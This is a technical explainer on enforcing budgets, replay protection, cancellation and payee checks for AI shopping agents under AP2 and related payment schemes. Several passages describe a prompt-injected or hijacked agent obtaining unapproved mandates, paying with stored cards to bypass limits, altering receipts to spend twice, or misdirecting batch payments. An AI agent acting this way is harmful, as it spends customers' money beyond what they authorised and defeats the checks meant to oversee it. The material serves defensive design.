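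AP2 requires ordinary deterministic code for these checks, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to agents. Verifiers also need to distrust unsigned information that arrives with a mandate. In AP2's sample code, the agent can attach risk data, such as a claim that the customer has already passed an extra identity check, and no verifier checks where the data came from. Aviv and colleagues propose that verifiers reject risk data unless an authorised source has signed it.

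A receipt names the verifier, gives the result and contains a hash of the mandate the verifier received. If the verifier refuses, it adds an error code. Some refusals are final, but `mandates_not_supported` means the verifier doesn't use mandates for this action. In that case, AP2 allows a fallback to an ordinary checkout. The provider's software should hand that checkout to the customer, because an agent that completes it alone with a stored card bypasses the mandate.

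### Whose signature the shop trusts

Shop A has no record of the customer's public key, so it needs some reason to believe the signature on the open mandate is genuine. AP2 describes two possible reasons.

The first is a user credential. An issuer that the shop already trusts, such as a bank, gives the customer a digital credential containing the customer's public key, and the trusted surface holds the private key. The customer can use the credential with many agents, and the shop doesn't need a relationship with any of the agents' providers. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) has a similar structure. The credential provider signs a first layer that identifies a key on the customer's device, the device key signs the customer's terms, and the agent key signs the purchase.

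Alternatively, a trusted agent provider can show the terms on its own trusted surface and sign the mandate itself once the customer approves. This is easier to launch because nobody has to issue credentials first, but every verifier must decide which providers to trust. UCP requires a platform that works this way to publish at least one signing key, which shops can use to check its signatures.

Losing the provider's key is far more dangerous than losing the agent key. A thief with the agent key can sign closed mandates, but these still have to fit an open mandate that the customer approved. The ink customer might receive $200 worth of unwanted cartridges from familiar shops. A thief with the provider's key can also write the open mandate, and could allow $5,000 at any shop and name an agent key that the thief controls. Every signature would be valid and the payment would satisfy every constraint.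 The thief could do the same to the provider's other customers.

AP2 therefore requires the provider to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach and prevent the agent from using it without the trusted surface. The rule has to cover use as well as access because an agent can cause harm without copying the key. Suppose the provider locks the key inside secure hardware but lets the agent call the signing service directly. A malicious product page could lead the agent to request a $600 mandate, and the service would sign it. The customer would see nothing, unlike the camera customer, who had a chance to notice the $80 limit, so the signing service should take requests only from the trusted surface.

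A user credential avoids this failure because the provider can't sign for the customer. But it shifts some risk to the customer's device, where malware might reach the key, and it doesn't help if the trusted surface displays the wrong terms. For a six-month mandate, it still looks like the better choice where issuers support it, because a mistake at one provider then can't expose all its customers.

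### Where other payment routes keep the terms

Under AP2, the agent carries the mandate and presents it to each verifier. Other payment methods leave the terms with whoever controls the money.

UK banks already offer something similar to a mandate for an agent. To set up a variable recurring payment (VRP), the customer authorises limits at the bank, and later payments within those limits need no further approval. According to *Create a payment mandate*, documentation from the payments company TrueLayer, a VRP mandate names one payee and can set start and end dates, a maximum per payment, and maximum totals for periods from a day to a year. The agent doesn't present these terms, so it can't leave one out.

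The ink limits, converted to pounds, would be £60 per payment and £200 per half-year. With one payee per mandate, the customer's four shops need four mandates, and a £200 limit on each would allow £800 per half-year. Splitting the £200 into four limits of £50 would cap each payment at £50, because TrueLayer requires the limit for a period to be at least as high as the limit for one payment. The agent then couldn't buy a £54 cartridge.

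The half-year should also start on the day of approval. If it follows the calendar, a customer who approves on June 1 gets a limit of about £33 for June and a new £200 limit in July. One bank, Monzo, doesn't support half-year limits, but a £200 yearly limit on a mandate that ends after six months would have the same effect. Paying a shop, rather than moving money between the customer's own accounts, requires a "commercial" VRP. Approval to go live with commercial VRPs can take about ten weeks, according to TrueLayer's *VRP integration checklist*.

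Card issuers can set limits through tokens, which stand in for the card number. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the issuer of a restricted token checks the merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves. An issuer can create such a token for one agent. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, similarly delegates a restricted card credential. Either can block a $75 payment, but if the agent gets a new token for each purchase, neither can enforce the $200 budget unless someone adds up the payments.

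Blockchain payments have no card issuer that could refuse them. The program that runs a digital currency enforces only the details that the customer's wallet signed. You and colleagues call the difference between those details and the mandate the "authority gap". They tested 12 ways to authorise a payment in stablecoins (digital currencies designed to hold a steady value), running 31,800 trials on local copies of real blockchain code.

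A widely used method of signing payments fixes the payee, amount and expiry, but lets anyone who holds the signature submit the payment. This was true of 98.7% of 26,653 sampled payments on Base, a blockchain network run by Coinbase. The submitter can't redirect the money, but the payment doesn't identify the order, so a shop could count the customer's $54 towards someone else's $54 order. Putting a hash of the mandate's terms into the payment's one-time number prevented this in all 300 trials, much as AP2's checkout hash does.

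These trials covered single payments of an exact amount from ordinary accounts, each controlled by one private key. A smart account is controlled by a program instead. The customer can delegate limited authority to the agent key, and the program can check each payment against a limit or running total before releasing the money. The trials didn't include such delegations, so their results don't show how reliable these programs are.

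| Route | Who checks the terms | Terms it can enforce | Where a bypass remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-carried mandate (AP2) | Shop, credential provider and card network | Amount, budget, payee, card, period and listed products | A shop charges a stored card without asking for the mandate |
| UK variable recurring payment | The customer's bank | One payee, amount per payment, total per period, dates | The agent uses a card or another account |
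| Agent-specific card token | Card issuer | Merchant, amount and expiry | A shop has stored the underlying card |
| Delegated payment token (ACP) | Issuer of the token | Merchant, amount and expiry | The agent pays with a stored card instead of the token |
| Smart-account delegation | The account's program | Recipient, amount, running total and period, if the program includes them | The agent can reach the owner's key or another account |

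The agent-carried mandate is the only one of these routes that gives the shop a list of permitted cartridges to check. But it works only where someone asks to see it, while a bank applies its VRP limits whatever the agent presents. A sensible provider would use both kinds of protection, for example by having the agent carry the AP2 mandates and giving it a card token that works only at the approved shops for up to $60. The agent could still pay outside these limits with any card stored in a shop account it can open, so the customer has to remove those cards, or the agent should buy from accounts that have none.

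### Stopping a mandate from working twice

Suppose the agent sends its $54 order and the connection drops before a receipt arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it tries again. If both attempts succeed, the customer pays $108 and gets two cartridges. Presenting a valid mandate a second time is called a replay, and it can happen without an attacker.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found that AP2 version 0.1 didn't require verifiers to record which mandates they had already accepted, or to confirm at the moment of payment that the mandate belonged to the current shop and task.

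Their repair is a program between the agent and the merchant that makes both checks. Each mandate contains a one-time number and a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action. The program recalculates the hash from the incoming request and checks that it matches. It also looks up the number and marks it as used in a single step, so two simultaneous requests can't both find it unused.

In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while the full version stopped all of them. The simpler verifier kept no record of earlier requests, so it couldn't detect repeats. When the checks were tested separately, the one-time number stopped only repeats in the same context, and the hash stopped only mandates redirected elsewhere. Both checks together took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 requests per second, most of it for signature verification,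 so delay is a poor reason to leave them out. The researchers, who work at eBay, used a mock shop, so delays in a real payment system could differ.

AP2 version 0.2, released two months later, largely fixes the problem of redirected mandates. Both closed mandates now contain the hash of the same signed checkout, so a payment approved for Shop A's order fails at Shop B. But the hash can't show whether the shop has already accepted the mandate, because an exact copy passes every signature and hash check.

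AP2 bans reusing an open mandate but relies mainly on the agent to obey. Under its *Security and Privacy Considerations*, credential providers, networks and processors "may", but need not, reject overlapping closed mandates. This puts the duty on the wrong party, because an agent that has fallen for a prompt injection is the one that will ignore the rule. Aviv and colleagues instead require verifiers to accept each closed mandate only once, and allow an open mandate to support several purchases only if its recurrence and budget constraints permit it. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) likewise lists the freshness of one-time numbers among the checks that AP2's specification leaves unenforced.

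Verifiers therefore have to remember three things about the ink mandate:

- which closed mandates they have accepted, for as long as they would still accept a copy
- how many purchases the agent has made and how much it has spent, for the full six months
- whether the customer has withdrawn the open mandate, until it would have expired anyway

Lan and colleagues keep each one-time number for 60 seconds and reject any mandate older than that. They also suggest allowing about five seconds for differences between clocks. A verifier that does this must also keep the numbers for longer, or it could accept a copy of a mandate that arrives after the number is deleted but before the mandate expires. Their method suits a closed mandate, which the agent uses immediately, but it would reject the open ink mandate a minute after the customer signed it.

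Some verifiers won't be able to keep a six-month total. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), an individual's proposal for a general authorisation format, has a sensible rule for a similar case. If a mandate includes a compulsory limit on how often the agent may act, a verifier that can't keep count must reject the mandate. A verifier that can't track the budget could likewise reject the mandate with AP2's `unresolved_constraint` error.

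Genuine retries, such as those after a dropped connection, have a simpler solution. TrueLayer has the company requesting a payment attach a unique identifier and reuse it when repeating the request, so the system doesn't treat the retry as a new payment. The ink agent's software could do the same. This doesn't stop a misled agent, which can attach a new identifier.

All of this protection is lost if the parties silently fall back to version 0.1. Aviv and colleagues showed that an agent's software could accept an address that differs by one character from the official AP2 identifier, and then use the older version. The software should require an exact match and abandon the purchase otherwise.

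### Expiry

The open ink mandate expires at the start of December 1, and verifiers should refuse any purchase after that. Aviv and colleagues point out that AP2 doesn't tie a receipt to the period in which its mandate was valid, so someone relying on an old receipt could settle a payment after the mandate has expired. The processor should therefore check the mandate's own dates before settling.

Mastercard's draft of Verifiable Intent is poorly suited to a six-month mandate. Under the draft, a customer's instructions to an independent agent remain valid for 24 hours to 30 days, and the agent's signed purchase for about five minutes. The draft lists automated replenishment among the uses for this arrangement, but a mandate from June 1 to November 30 lasts 183 days. The customer would have to approve seven consecutive mandates of up to 30 days each to cover it.

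Each renewal should carry forward the remaining budget. If the agent spends $54 of a $200 budget in the first 30 days, the second mandate should allow $146. If seven mandates each allowed a fresh $200 instead, the agent could spend $1,400. Monthly approval lets the customer see what the agent has spent and correct a mistake sooner. But it takes effort, and people who approve the same screen every month may stop reading it. The provider still shouldn't renew the mandate itself, because the authority the customer granted would then last as long as the provider kept signing.

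An open mandate can also stop working before it expires. It names one agent key, so if the provider replaces that key, the agent can no longer sign valid purchases and the customer has to approve a new mandate.

### Changing the terms

Nobody can edit a signed mandate, because any change invalidates the signature. A bank-held mandate could in principle allow changes, but TrueLayer's doesn't. Instead, the company has to create a new mandate and get the customer to authorise it. It can also revoke the old one, but doesn't have to.

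Replacing an agent's mandate should require revoking the old one. If the customer lowers the limit per purchase from $60 to $40, the agent can still spend $54 under the old mandate while it remains valid. Two overlapping mandates can also double the budget, since each has its own $200. The provider should cancel the first mandate, wait for any purchase under way to finish or fail, and then ask the customer to approve a second mandate for the remaining budget. This may leave the customer without a working mandate for a few minutes, but such a short delay hardly matters when buying ink.

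### Cancelling while a purchase is under way

Verifiers need to know when a mandate is cancelled, because deleting it from the agent's files leaves any other copies with valid signatures. AP2's core specification has no procedure for withdrawing an open mandate before it expires, so each provider has to arrange this with the companies that check its mandates. Kroehl's format includes a web address where a verifier can check whether the issuer has revoked the authorisation. If that address doesn't respond, a verifier handling payments should refuse the payment, since a delayed purchase does less harm than a payment the customer tried to stop.

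The most important company for the ink customer to tell is the credential provider, because no new AP2 payment can go ahead unless the provider releases a credential. The agent provider should disable the agent key as well. A US customer who pays from a personal bank account should also notify the bank directly, since telling only the agent provider may not end their liability under Regulation E.

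Suppose the customer presses "cancel" on July 6, just as the agent is buying the $54 cartridge. The result depends on how far the order has progressed.

| Progress of the order | What can still stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't signed the closed mandates | The agent provider disables the agent key |
| The agent has signed, but the credential provider hasn't replied | The credential provider sees the cancellation and refuses |
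| The credential provider has released a payment credential | The credential provider invalidates it before the processor uses it |
| The processor has taken the $54 | Only the shop, by cancelling the order or accepting a return |

AP2 mentions invalidating a payment credential as a response to overlapping mandates, and the same mechanism would work for a cancellation. The credential provider has to check for cancellations when it releases the credential. If it relies on a list it downloaded that morning, it will approve a payment whose mandate was cancelled later that day. A short lifetime for closed mandates limits the damage from such a mistake. If they last about five minutes, as in Verifiable Intent, an unused one soon expires, and the agent can't sign another once the provider has disabled the agent key.

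Other payment routes may leave less time. A payment under a VRP mandate starts as authorised and, according to TrueLayer, normally settles within seconds. In all 12 blockchain configurations that You et al. examined, a cancellation worked only if the blockchain recorded it before the payment.

If it's too late to stop the payment, the trusted surface should tell the customer that the agent can't start new purchases, that $54 is still going to Shop A, and how to ask the shop to cancel the order. If it displays only "Mandate cancelled", the customer could think that no more money will leave the account.

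## Enforcing limits on amount and frequency

Enforcing the $200 budget requires tracking purchases still in progress as well as past ones, because both can use up the money. An agent can overspend under a correctly signed mandate if the customer chose the wrong kind of limit, or if whoever enforces the mandate loses track of the total.

### What each limit leaves open

| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
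|---|---|---|
| $60 per payment | One large purchase | Ten purchases of $60, costing $600 |
| Five purchases | A long run of orders | Five purchases at any price |
| $200 at each shop | Heavy spending at one shop | $400 at two shops, and more with every shop added |
| $60 a month | Repeated purchases in one month | $360 over six months |
| $200 in total | Spending above $200 | A single $200 purchase on the first day |

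If a mandate sets a budget, a limit on each payment and a maximum number of payments, the most an agent can spend is the budget or the payment limit multiplied by the maximum number of payments, whichever is smaller. In the ink mandate, the budget is smaller. A limit on each payment is weak on its own because an agent can get around it by splitting an order, for example by paying for a $75 order in payments of $40 and $35.

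Limits per payee are easy to mistake for a budget. Dakota, a payments platform with a beta service for agents, calls this the most common way a mandate ends up authorising more than intended. If three payees share a monthly limit of $10,000, they can receive $10,000 a month in total. If each has its own limit of $10,000, they can receive $30,000, and adding a fourth payee with the same limit raises the total to $40,000 even though the existing limits stay the same. A limit per payee is still useful as an extra restriction, provided the mandate also has a budget covering all payees.

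### The ink ledger

Suppose the agent has spent $162 of its $200 budget on ink cartridges. Two copies of the agent then detect that the ink is low, and each requests a $30 purchase at the same moment. The verifier approves the first request because it would bring the total to $192. It checks the second against the same $162 total, because it has not yet recorded the first, and approves that too. The customer has now spent $222, which is $22 over budget.

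Under AP2's budget constraint, the verifier compares the requested amount plus earlier approved amounts with the maximum, then adds the new amount to the total after approval. AP2 doesn't rule out another request being checked between these two steps, so two requests could each pass the check but together exceed the maximum.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested the same mistake in code that limits spending on fees for running AI models. When several agents drew on one budget at once, the flawed code went over the limit in all 30 runs. Three corrected versions, including an ordinary counter that handled one request at a time, never did. With only one agent, even a simple four-line counter stayed within the limit in all 30 runs, so a developer who tests with one agent may never see the problem.

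The solution is to reserve the money before paying. The ledger checks the limits and records a reservation in one atomic step, meaning that the step either happens completely or not at all and no other request can interrupt it. For the ink mandate, in cents:

```text
reserve(order_id, amount):          # one atomic step
    if order_id is already in the ledger:
        return its existing result  # a retry, not a new order
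    if amount > 6000: refuse
    if spent + reserved + amount > 20000: refuse
    if completed_orders + reserved_orders + 1 > 5: refuse
    record the order as RESERVED

settle(order_id, charged):          # the payment went through
    change the order from RESERVED to SPENT, at the charged amount

release(order_id):                  # the payment can no longer happen
    change the order from RESERVED to RELEASED
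```

The agent can pay only after the reservation succeeds. The two $30 requests now have different results:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three purchases are complete | $162 | $0 | $38 |
| The first $30 request succeeds | $162 | $30 | $8 |
| The second $30 request fails | $162 | $30 | $8 |
| The first payment goes through | $192 | $0 | $8 |

If the first payment fails, the ledger releases the $30 and the agent can try the second order again.

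In a business example from *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), two payments of $4,000 each arrive together when an agent has $5,000 left for the month. The ledger reserves the money for one and refuses the other. The paper describes a product design by five executives of ChainIT, the company that sells the product, and reports no tests. But atomic reservation, which means checking the balance and reserving the money in a single step, doesn't depend on that product, because any ordinary database can do it.

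Enforcing a spending limit depends on when payments are recorded as well as on adding them up correctly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that a ledger that records spending only when a receipt arrives misses payments already in progress. The spending check in *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, adds up the day's "settled or consumed" records. The check could approve two payments before either appears in those records, unless another part of the system holds back the second request.

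### Payments that never get a reply

A reservation can easily be settled if the shop confirms the payment or released if the bank declines it, but it is difficult to resolve if no reply arrives. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel business whose agent sends a $200 hotel payment and receives no reply before the timeout. The business pauses the agent. The payment may have gone through with only the reply lost, or it may still be waiting at the payment provider and go through minutes later.

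The ledger therefore shouldn't release the money just because a payment has timed out. If it released the $30 held for an ink payment and the agent spent that money elsewhere, the original payment could still go through and take the total over $200. Under Nandi and colleagues' stricter rule, a payment stops counting as outstanding only when it has completed or can no longer happen. Pausing the agent or sending a cancellation request doesn't meet that standard.

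One payment service records each payment before giving anyone the authority to make it. It then records that it is about to send the payment instruction, so that it doesn't send the instruction again after a crash. If the provider's reply goes missing, the service asks the provider what happened. In eight test cases, a simulated client sent 24 requests, some of them invalid or repeated, and the service asked the provider to take money only once per case.

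The researchers also proved, using software that checks mathematical proofs, that a service can prevent further payments without knowing which payments happened. If the service stops accepting new payments and waits until nothing is outstanding, no more money can leave, but it may not know whether the hotel received its $200 until the provider supplies a reliable answer. An agent provider needs that answer before it can tell the customer how much of the budget remains.

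All the tests used a simulated provider that always gave correct answers eventually. Even so, when several workers ran at once, the researchers' own service sometimes processed the provider's replies in the wrong order and recorded conflicting results. They fixed this by making each lookup and its ledger update a single step.

This caution can leave the customer with less to spend than the limit should allow. If the service crashes just before sending a $30 payment, the ledger keeps the $30 reserved because it doesn't show whether the payment was sent. The ink customer would then have $8 available instead of $38. The provider should tell the customer why, and have someone check with the payment company if the reservation stays open for more than a day or so.

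### When the charge differs from the reservation

The final charge for a cartridge should match the shop's signed price, but other purchases are less predictable. If an agent books a $50 restaurant meal and the restaurant can add a tip of up to 20% afterwards, the ledger should reserve $60. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* has the same rule of reserving the limit plus the permitted excess for any payment provider that lets charges exceed an approved limit.

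Reserving too much can block purchases that the budget would cover. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what the model calls actually cost, because nobody knows in advance how much text a model will produce. On a $200 ink budget, a margin like that would block the first cartridge. Shops quote prices before a sale, so a purchasing agent usually needs little or no margin.

Purchases in a foreign currency need a margin too. At $1.15 to the euro, a €150 hotel room costs $172.50. A ledger that adds 3% for fees and exchange-rate movements would reserve about $178, and if the card issuer charged $175, it would release the other $3. The mandate should name the source of the exchange rate, or two verifiers could disagree about a purchase close to the limit. AP2 avoids the problem by rejecting any payment whose currency differs from that of the amount limit. This works for an agent that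 buys ink, but it would prevent an agent that books travel from paying hotels that charge in other currencies.

Card payments can also change in ways that a simple running total would get wrong. The events in Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* include orders that a merchant charges in parts, charges above the amount held, and charges with no earlier hold. If a shop ships a $54 order in two parcels and charges $31 and then $23, the ledger should add both amounts but count one purchase. If an unexpected charge takes the total above $200, the ledger still has to record it, because leaving it out would hide the overspending and let the agent spend more.

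A refund differs from a release because the payment did happen, and under the ink customer's terms it still counts towards the $200. If a customer chooses to let refunds restore the budget, the ledger shouldn't add the money back just because a card transaction is marked "returned". Dakota notes that this status doesn't prove that the money has reached the customer. If the mandate has monthly limits, the refund should be credited to the month of the original purchase. Otherwise, returning July's cartridge in September would let the agent spend more than September's limit.

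A limit also needs a rule on whether fees count towards it. Dakota counts its customers' own fees, so a payment of 100 with a fee of 10 uses 110 of the limit. This is like including delivery in the ink mandate's $60.

### Scheduled payments and new periods

An office agent may approve an invoice on July 5 and schedule the payment for July 30. If the ledger doesn't count the scheduled payment, the agent can spend the money before then, and nobody finds out until the payment fails on July 30. Dakota subtracts scheduled payments from the remaining budget it reports. In its example, an agent has spent 4,500 in July and scheduled another 1,000, which leaves 14,500. A payment scheduled for August would reduce August's budget, and an overdue payment reduces the current month's.

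Dakota warns that this figure is advisory and doesn't reserve any money. Another payment can use the money first, and the real check takes place on the due date. An office could reserve money for its rent as soon as it schedules the payment, but that money would then be unavailable for weeks, even for more urgent bills.

Limits that reset need a precisely defined period. Under a limit of $60 per calendar month, an agent can spend $60 on July 31 and another $60 on August 1. A rolling limit of $60 in any 30 days would prevent this, but it can also block regular bills. In most years, $60 payments on February 15 and March 15 are only 28 days apart, so the second would fail. Dakota uses calendar periods for this reason.

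The time zone also affects which period a payment counts towards. Dakota's periods follow UTC, the international reference time. For a customer one hour ahead of UTC, a payment due at 00:25 on August 1 falls at 23:25 on July 31 in UTC and counts towards July. A daily series of ten payments starting at 00:25 on July 29, local time, would put four payments in July instead of the three on the customer's calendar. The customer's own time zone would be easier to understand, but the mandate would need to fix it on the day of approval so that travelling doesn't move the boundary.

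The ink mandate avoids most of this because its $200 limit never resets. AP2's budget also has one maximum and no period. AP2's only way to limit spending by month is the recurrence constraint, which requires a minimum time between uses of the mandate. A monthly frequency with a $60 limit allows one purchase of up to $60 a month, but can't allow several purchases that total up to $60. AP2 also doesn't define whether "monthly" means a new calendar month or a certain number of days.

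### Who keeps the running total

AP2's budget and recurrence limits require someone to keep a running total of spending and purchases, but AP2 does not specify who. Most of the companies involved in an ink purchase have too little information to do it.

| Company | What it can count |
|---|---|
| Shop A | Its own orders |
| Shop A's payment processor | Payments at the shops it serves |
| Card network | Payments on its own cards |
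| Credential provider | Every payment for which it releases a credential |
| Agent provider | Every purchase its agent reports or asks it to sign |

AP2's *Implementation Considerations* makes the shopping agent responsible for preventing double spending. Deterministic code can do this instead of the language model. The documentation suggests that such code check each closed mandate before the agent key signs it, which would be a natural point to reserve the money. AP2 also says receipts must be protected from the agent's language model, since the protocol is designed on the assumption that prompt injection can't be reliably prevented and that any agent is a potential attacker. A model that could alter receipts could make a completed purchase look rejected, so that the same money could be spent again.

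The credential provider is a better place for the main ledger. The ink mandate names one card, so one credential provider sees every purchase made under the mandate, whichever shop the agent uses, and can refuse to release the credential. The agent provider can keep a second ledger to catch mistakes earlier, but the customer shouldn't have to rely on that ledger alone.

If a mandate allows cards from two wallets, each wallet's credential provider sees only part of the spending, and each could allow the full $200. To enforce the limit, the providers would have to share a ledger, or the customer would have to split the budget between the wallets. Splitting is simple but can leave some of the budget unusable. With $100 allotted to each wallet, the agent could buy one $54 cartridge from each, but it couldn't buy a third with the remaining $92 because each wallet would have only $46 left.

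Whoever keeps the ledger also has to decide how to handle failed payments. AP2's budget rule has no step for subtracting an approved amount if the payment later fails. Read literally, the rule counts a $54 payment against the ink budget even if the card issuer declines it. The recurrence rule similarly counts presentations of the mandate, so a failed attempt could use up one of the five purchases. Both rules err on the side of caution, but two declined payments would use up $108 of the customer's budget without buying anything. A release step, which subtracts the approved amount when a payment fails, would fix this.

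A ledger can count only the payments that reach it. In Nandi and colleagues' tests, two sets of records looked identical even though one case included an extra payment made by another route, and no check of the records alone could tell the two cases apart. A ledger total of $162 therefore leaves out anything the agent spent by bypassing the ledger.

### Refuse, hold or ask

When an action would cross a limit, the system can refuse it, hold it until something changes, or ask the customer. The right response depends on why the action would cross the limit.

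A request for a $75 cartridge under a hard limit of $60 should fail, because waiting won't make the cartridge cheaper. But it makes sense to hold the second $30 request in the ink ledger until the first settles or fails, because the first may not use the money it reserved. Holding also makes sense when the ledger is temporarily unavailable. When Dakota can't add up an agent's earlier spending, it takes the stricter approach of reporting the remaining budget as "?" and refusing payments until someone fixes the data.

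Asking the customer is appropriate when they might reasonably make an exception, but the exception risks becoming permanent. Blackburn and colleagues give an example in which Jane, a finance director, lets an agent pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent then proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier. Jane can approve payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 also need a second person's approval.

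The system provisionally reserves the money and shows both people the same payment, including the supplier's bank account. Their approval applies only to those details, so changing the account would cancel the approval. Once both have approved, the system checks the company's rules again and allows one payment. The agent's own limits stay at $5,000 and $25,000, and its next proposal has to fit within them.

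The same principle applies if the limit is $60 and an ink cartridge goes up to $75. If the customer approves the purchase, the agent may buy that one cartridge from that shop at that price, but the limit stays at $60 for later purchases. A customer who wants to allow $75 from now on can sign a new mandate. That is a different decision, so it should have a separate screen.

*Provable Authority* doesn't settle whether an approved exception counts toward the agent's ordinary budget. Jane's $50,000 payment presumably doesn't, since it is twice the agent's monthly limit. For the ink customer, who asked to spend no more than $200, it seems safer to count the $75. If the agent has already spent $162, the approval screen should show that this purchase would bring the total to $237 and leave nothing for further ink, since the customer may prefer to wait.

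An unanswered request shouldn't block the budget indefinitely. The ledger can reserve the $75 while the customer decides and release it after a day without a reply. Unlike a payment that has timed out, this one is not yet authorized, so it can't go through after the release.

### When counting works better than adding

When a limit applies only to exceptions and not to ordinary payments, limiting the number of exceptions can protect the customer better than limiting their amount. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a finance agent that must make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units.

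Before leaving, the payer approves the original recipient and one alternative for each of the four payments. The agent may switch at most one payment to its alternative, so there are five acceptable plans: no switch, or a switch of any one payment. The business later decides to send the 12-unit payment to its alternative recipient. When the payments fall due, the payment service can't yet verify that decision, and an attacker has taken control of the agent.

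The attacker can't invent recipients or amounts, but can combine payments from different plans. Suppose the service limits the total paid to alternative recipients. That limit has to be at least 12 units, or the correct plan would fail. The attacker sends the first payment, of 12 units, to its original recipient, who should no longer receive it. The attacker then sends the three 4-unit payments to their alternative recipients. These payments also total 12 units, so they fit within the limit, and all 24 units go to the wrong people.

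If the service allows only one payment, of any size, to an alternative recipient, the attacker can still misdirect the 12 units and one of the 4-unit payments. The other two payments can only go to their original, correct recipients, so the loss falls to 16 units.

In these circumstances, no rule could block the attack without also blocking a plan that the payer approved. The attacker's four payments are identical to those of another acceptable plan, the one that switches only the second payment, so the service can't tell the two apart.

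The general result for a batch in which the agent may switch up to *q* payments, without changing their amounts, is:

> Wrong payments under an amount limit = H + K
>
> Wrong payments under a count limit = H + S

H is the sum of the *q* largest payments. K is the largest sum the attacker can make from the remaining payments without exceeding H, and S is the sum of the next *q* largest payments. In the example, H is 12, K is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, and S is 4. Counting helps when many small payments can fit into an allowance meant for a large one. Counting makes no difference when all the payments are equal or when the agent may switch at least half of them.

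Zheng and colleagues prove that, with *n* payments of which *q* (fewer than half) can be switched, a count limit can reduce the worst-case loss by at most a fraction (*n* − 2*q*) / (2(*n* − *q*)). For four payments and one switch, that is one third, so the fall from 24 to 16 in the example is the largest possible reduction.

More varied amounts gave smaller reductions. With batches of 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of them switchable, the worst-case loss fell by about 16% to 17% on simulated bank transactions and by 10% to 13% on amounts from a set of test scenarios. With 760 of the scenarios' original payment sequences and one switch allowed, the reduction was only 2.7%, and 474 of the sequences showed none. In one local test with real wallet software, the loss fell by 13.7% and all 37 acceptable plans still went through.

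These are worst-case calculations on recipients and switches that the researchers made up, and they don't show how often such attacks happen. The team also widened the range of batch sizes and switch limits after earlier results showed small gains. Three of the four authors work at FluxA, a payments company that may have an interest in selling controls of this kind, but they acknowledge that an ordinary counter gives the same protection if set correctly.

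The result assumes that the payer's system is trustworthy, that one shared ledger covers every route by which the agent can make these payments, and that the payments cannot wait until the service can verify the final plan. If they can wait, verification reduces the loss to zero, which is better than either limit. An office that lets an agent use a supplier's new bank account should therefore wait for confirmation where possible, and otherwise allow one such change per batch rather than capping the total dollar value of the changes.

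### Order size and exposure in investing

An investment agent needs a ledger of its holdings because total spending is a poor measure of the customer's risk. The usual controls are a maximum order size, which catches mistakes such as an extra zero, and a maximum exposure, which limits how much the customer has at stake in one company or overall.

Exposure has to include orders that haven't gone through yet. Suppose a customer allows at most $300 in any one company. The agent holds shares worth $180 and has an open order to buy another $80 worth, so it can order at most $40 more. A check that counted only the shares already held would allow $120 more, and if both orders went through, the customer would have $380 in the company. This is the two-requests problem from the ink ledger, and reserving the money solves it here too.

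An order to sell $100 of shares shouldn't lower the agent's counted exposure by $100 until the shares are sold. A buy order needs a maximum price, since an order to buy ten shares at the market price has no fixed cost to reserve against the limit.

In the United States, brokers already have to run checks like these. The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They need controls reasonably designed to stop orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or that appear to duplicate earlier orders. The broker must run the checks before the order reaches the market. With narrow exceptions, it must also keep them under its own direct and exclusive control, so it can't rely only on checks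 by the customer's or an agent provider's software.

The rule's structure suits agents, but it protects brokers and markets more than an individual's mandate. A broker might set a $50,000 limit for a customer who has told an agent to invest no more than $1,000. An order for $5,000 would pass the broker's check. The customer needs the broker to enforce the $1,000 limit too, or an account that holds only $1,000 and can't borrow.

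A limit on losses is much harder to guarantee than a limit on amount or frequency. The customer might tell the agent to sell if a $1,000 investment falls to $800, but its value can drop from $850 to $600 overnight without anyone trading in between. The agent would then sell at $600, as instructed, and the customer would lose $400. A customer who can't afford to lose more than $200 should let the agent buy at most $200 of shares, without borrowing or selling shares it doesn't own.

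## Enforcing limits on payee and purpose

The agent can pay the wrong shop even if the ledger counts every dollar correctly. A verifier enforcing "only the four shops you selected" has to decide whether the business requesting payment is one of those four. This is harder than comparing two amounts because payment systems have no single name for a shop.

### Ways to name a payee

| Identifier | Who assigns it | How it can mislead |
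|---|---|---|
| Name | The shop | Anyone can trade under a similar name |
| Website | A domain registrar | An address can lapse, change hands or closely resemble another |
| Merchant identifier | The payment company that handles the shop's card sales | One shop may have several, and they can change if it switches payment company |
| Bank account | The shop's bank | It identifies the payee only for bank transfers, and honest shops sometimes change it |
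| Category code | The payment company that handles the shop's card sales | Thousands of shops share each code, so it identifies none of them |

A name alone is weak evidence of a payee's identity. The British footwear brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its website closed after Next bought the brand. Fraudsters then set up copycat sites. In June the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers to shoppers, according to RUSI. An agent whose payee list contained only the name "Russell & Bromley" could easily have accepted a copycat. A list with the old web address would have excluded the copycats until somebody else acquired that address.

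AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* doesn't specify whether a payee has to match the mandate's list by identifier, name or website. Two of its examples leave out the required identifier. If Shop A moves to a new web address, a verifier that compares identifiers will still accept it, but one that compares whole records will refuse it.

Checking the shop's signature would be safer. Shops already sign their checkouts under AP2, so the list could record each shop's public key next to its name. A copycat using the same name couldn't produce the signature. But a matching key shows only that the same business has come back, so somebody still has to confirm on the day of approval that the key belongs to the shop the customer knows.

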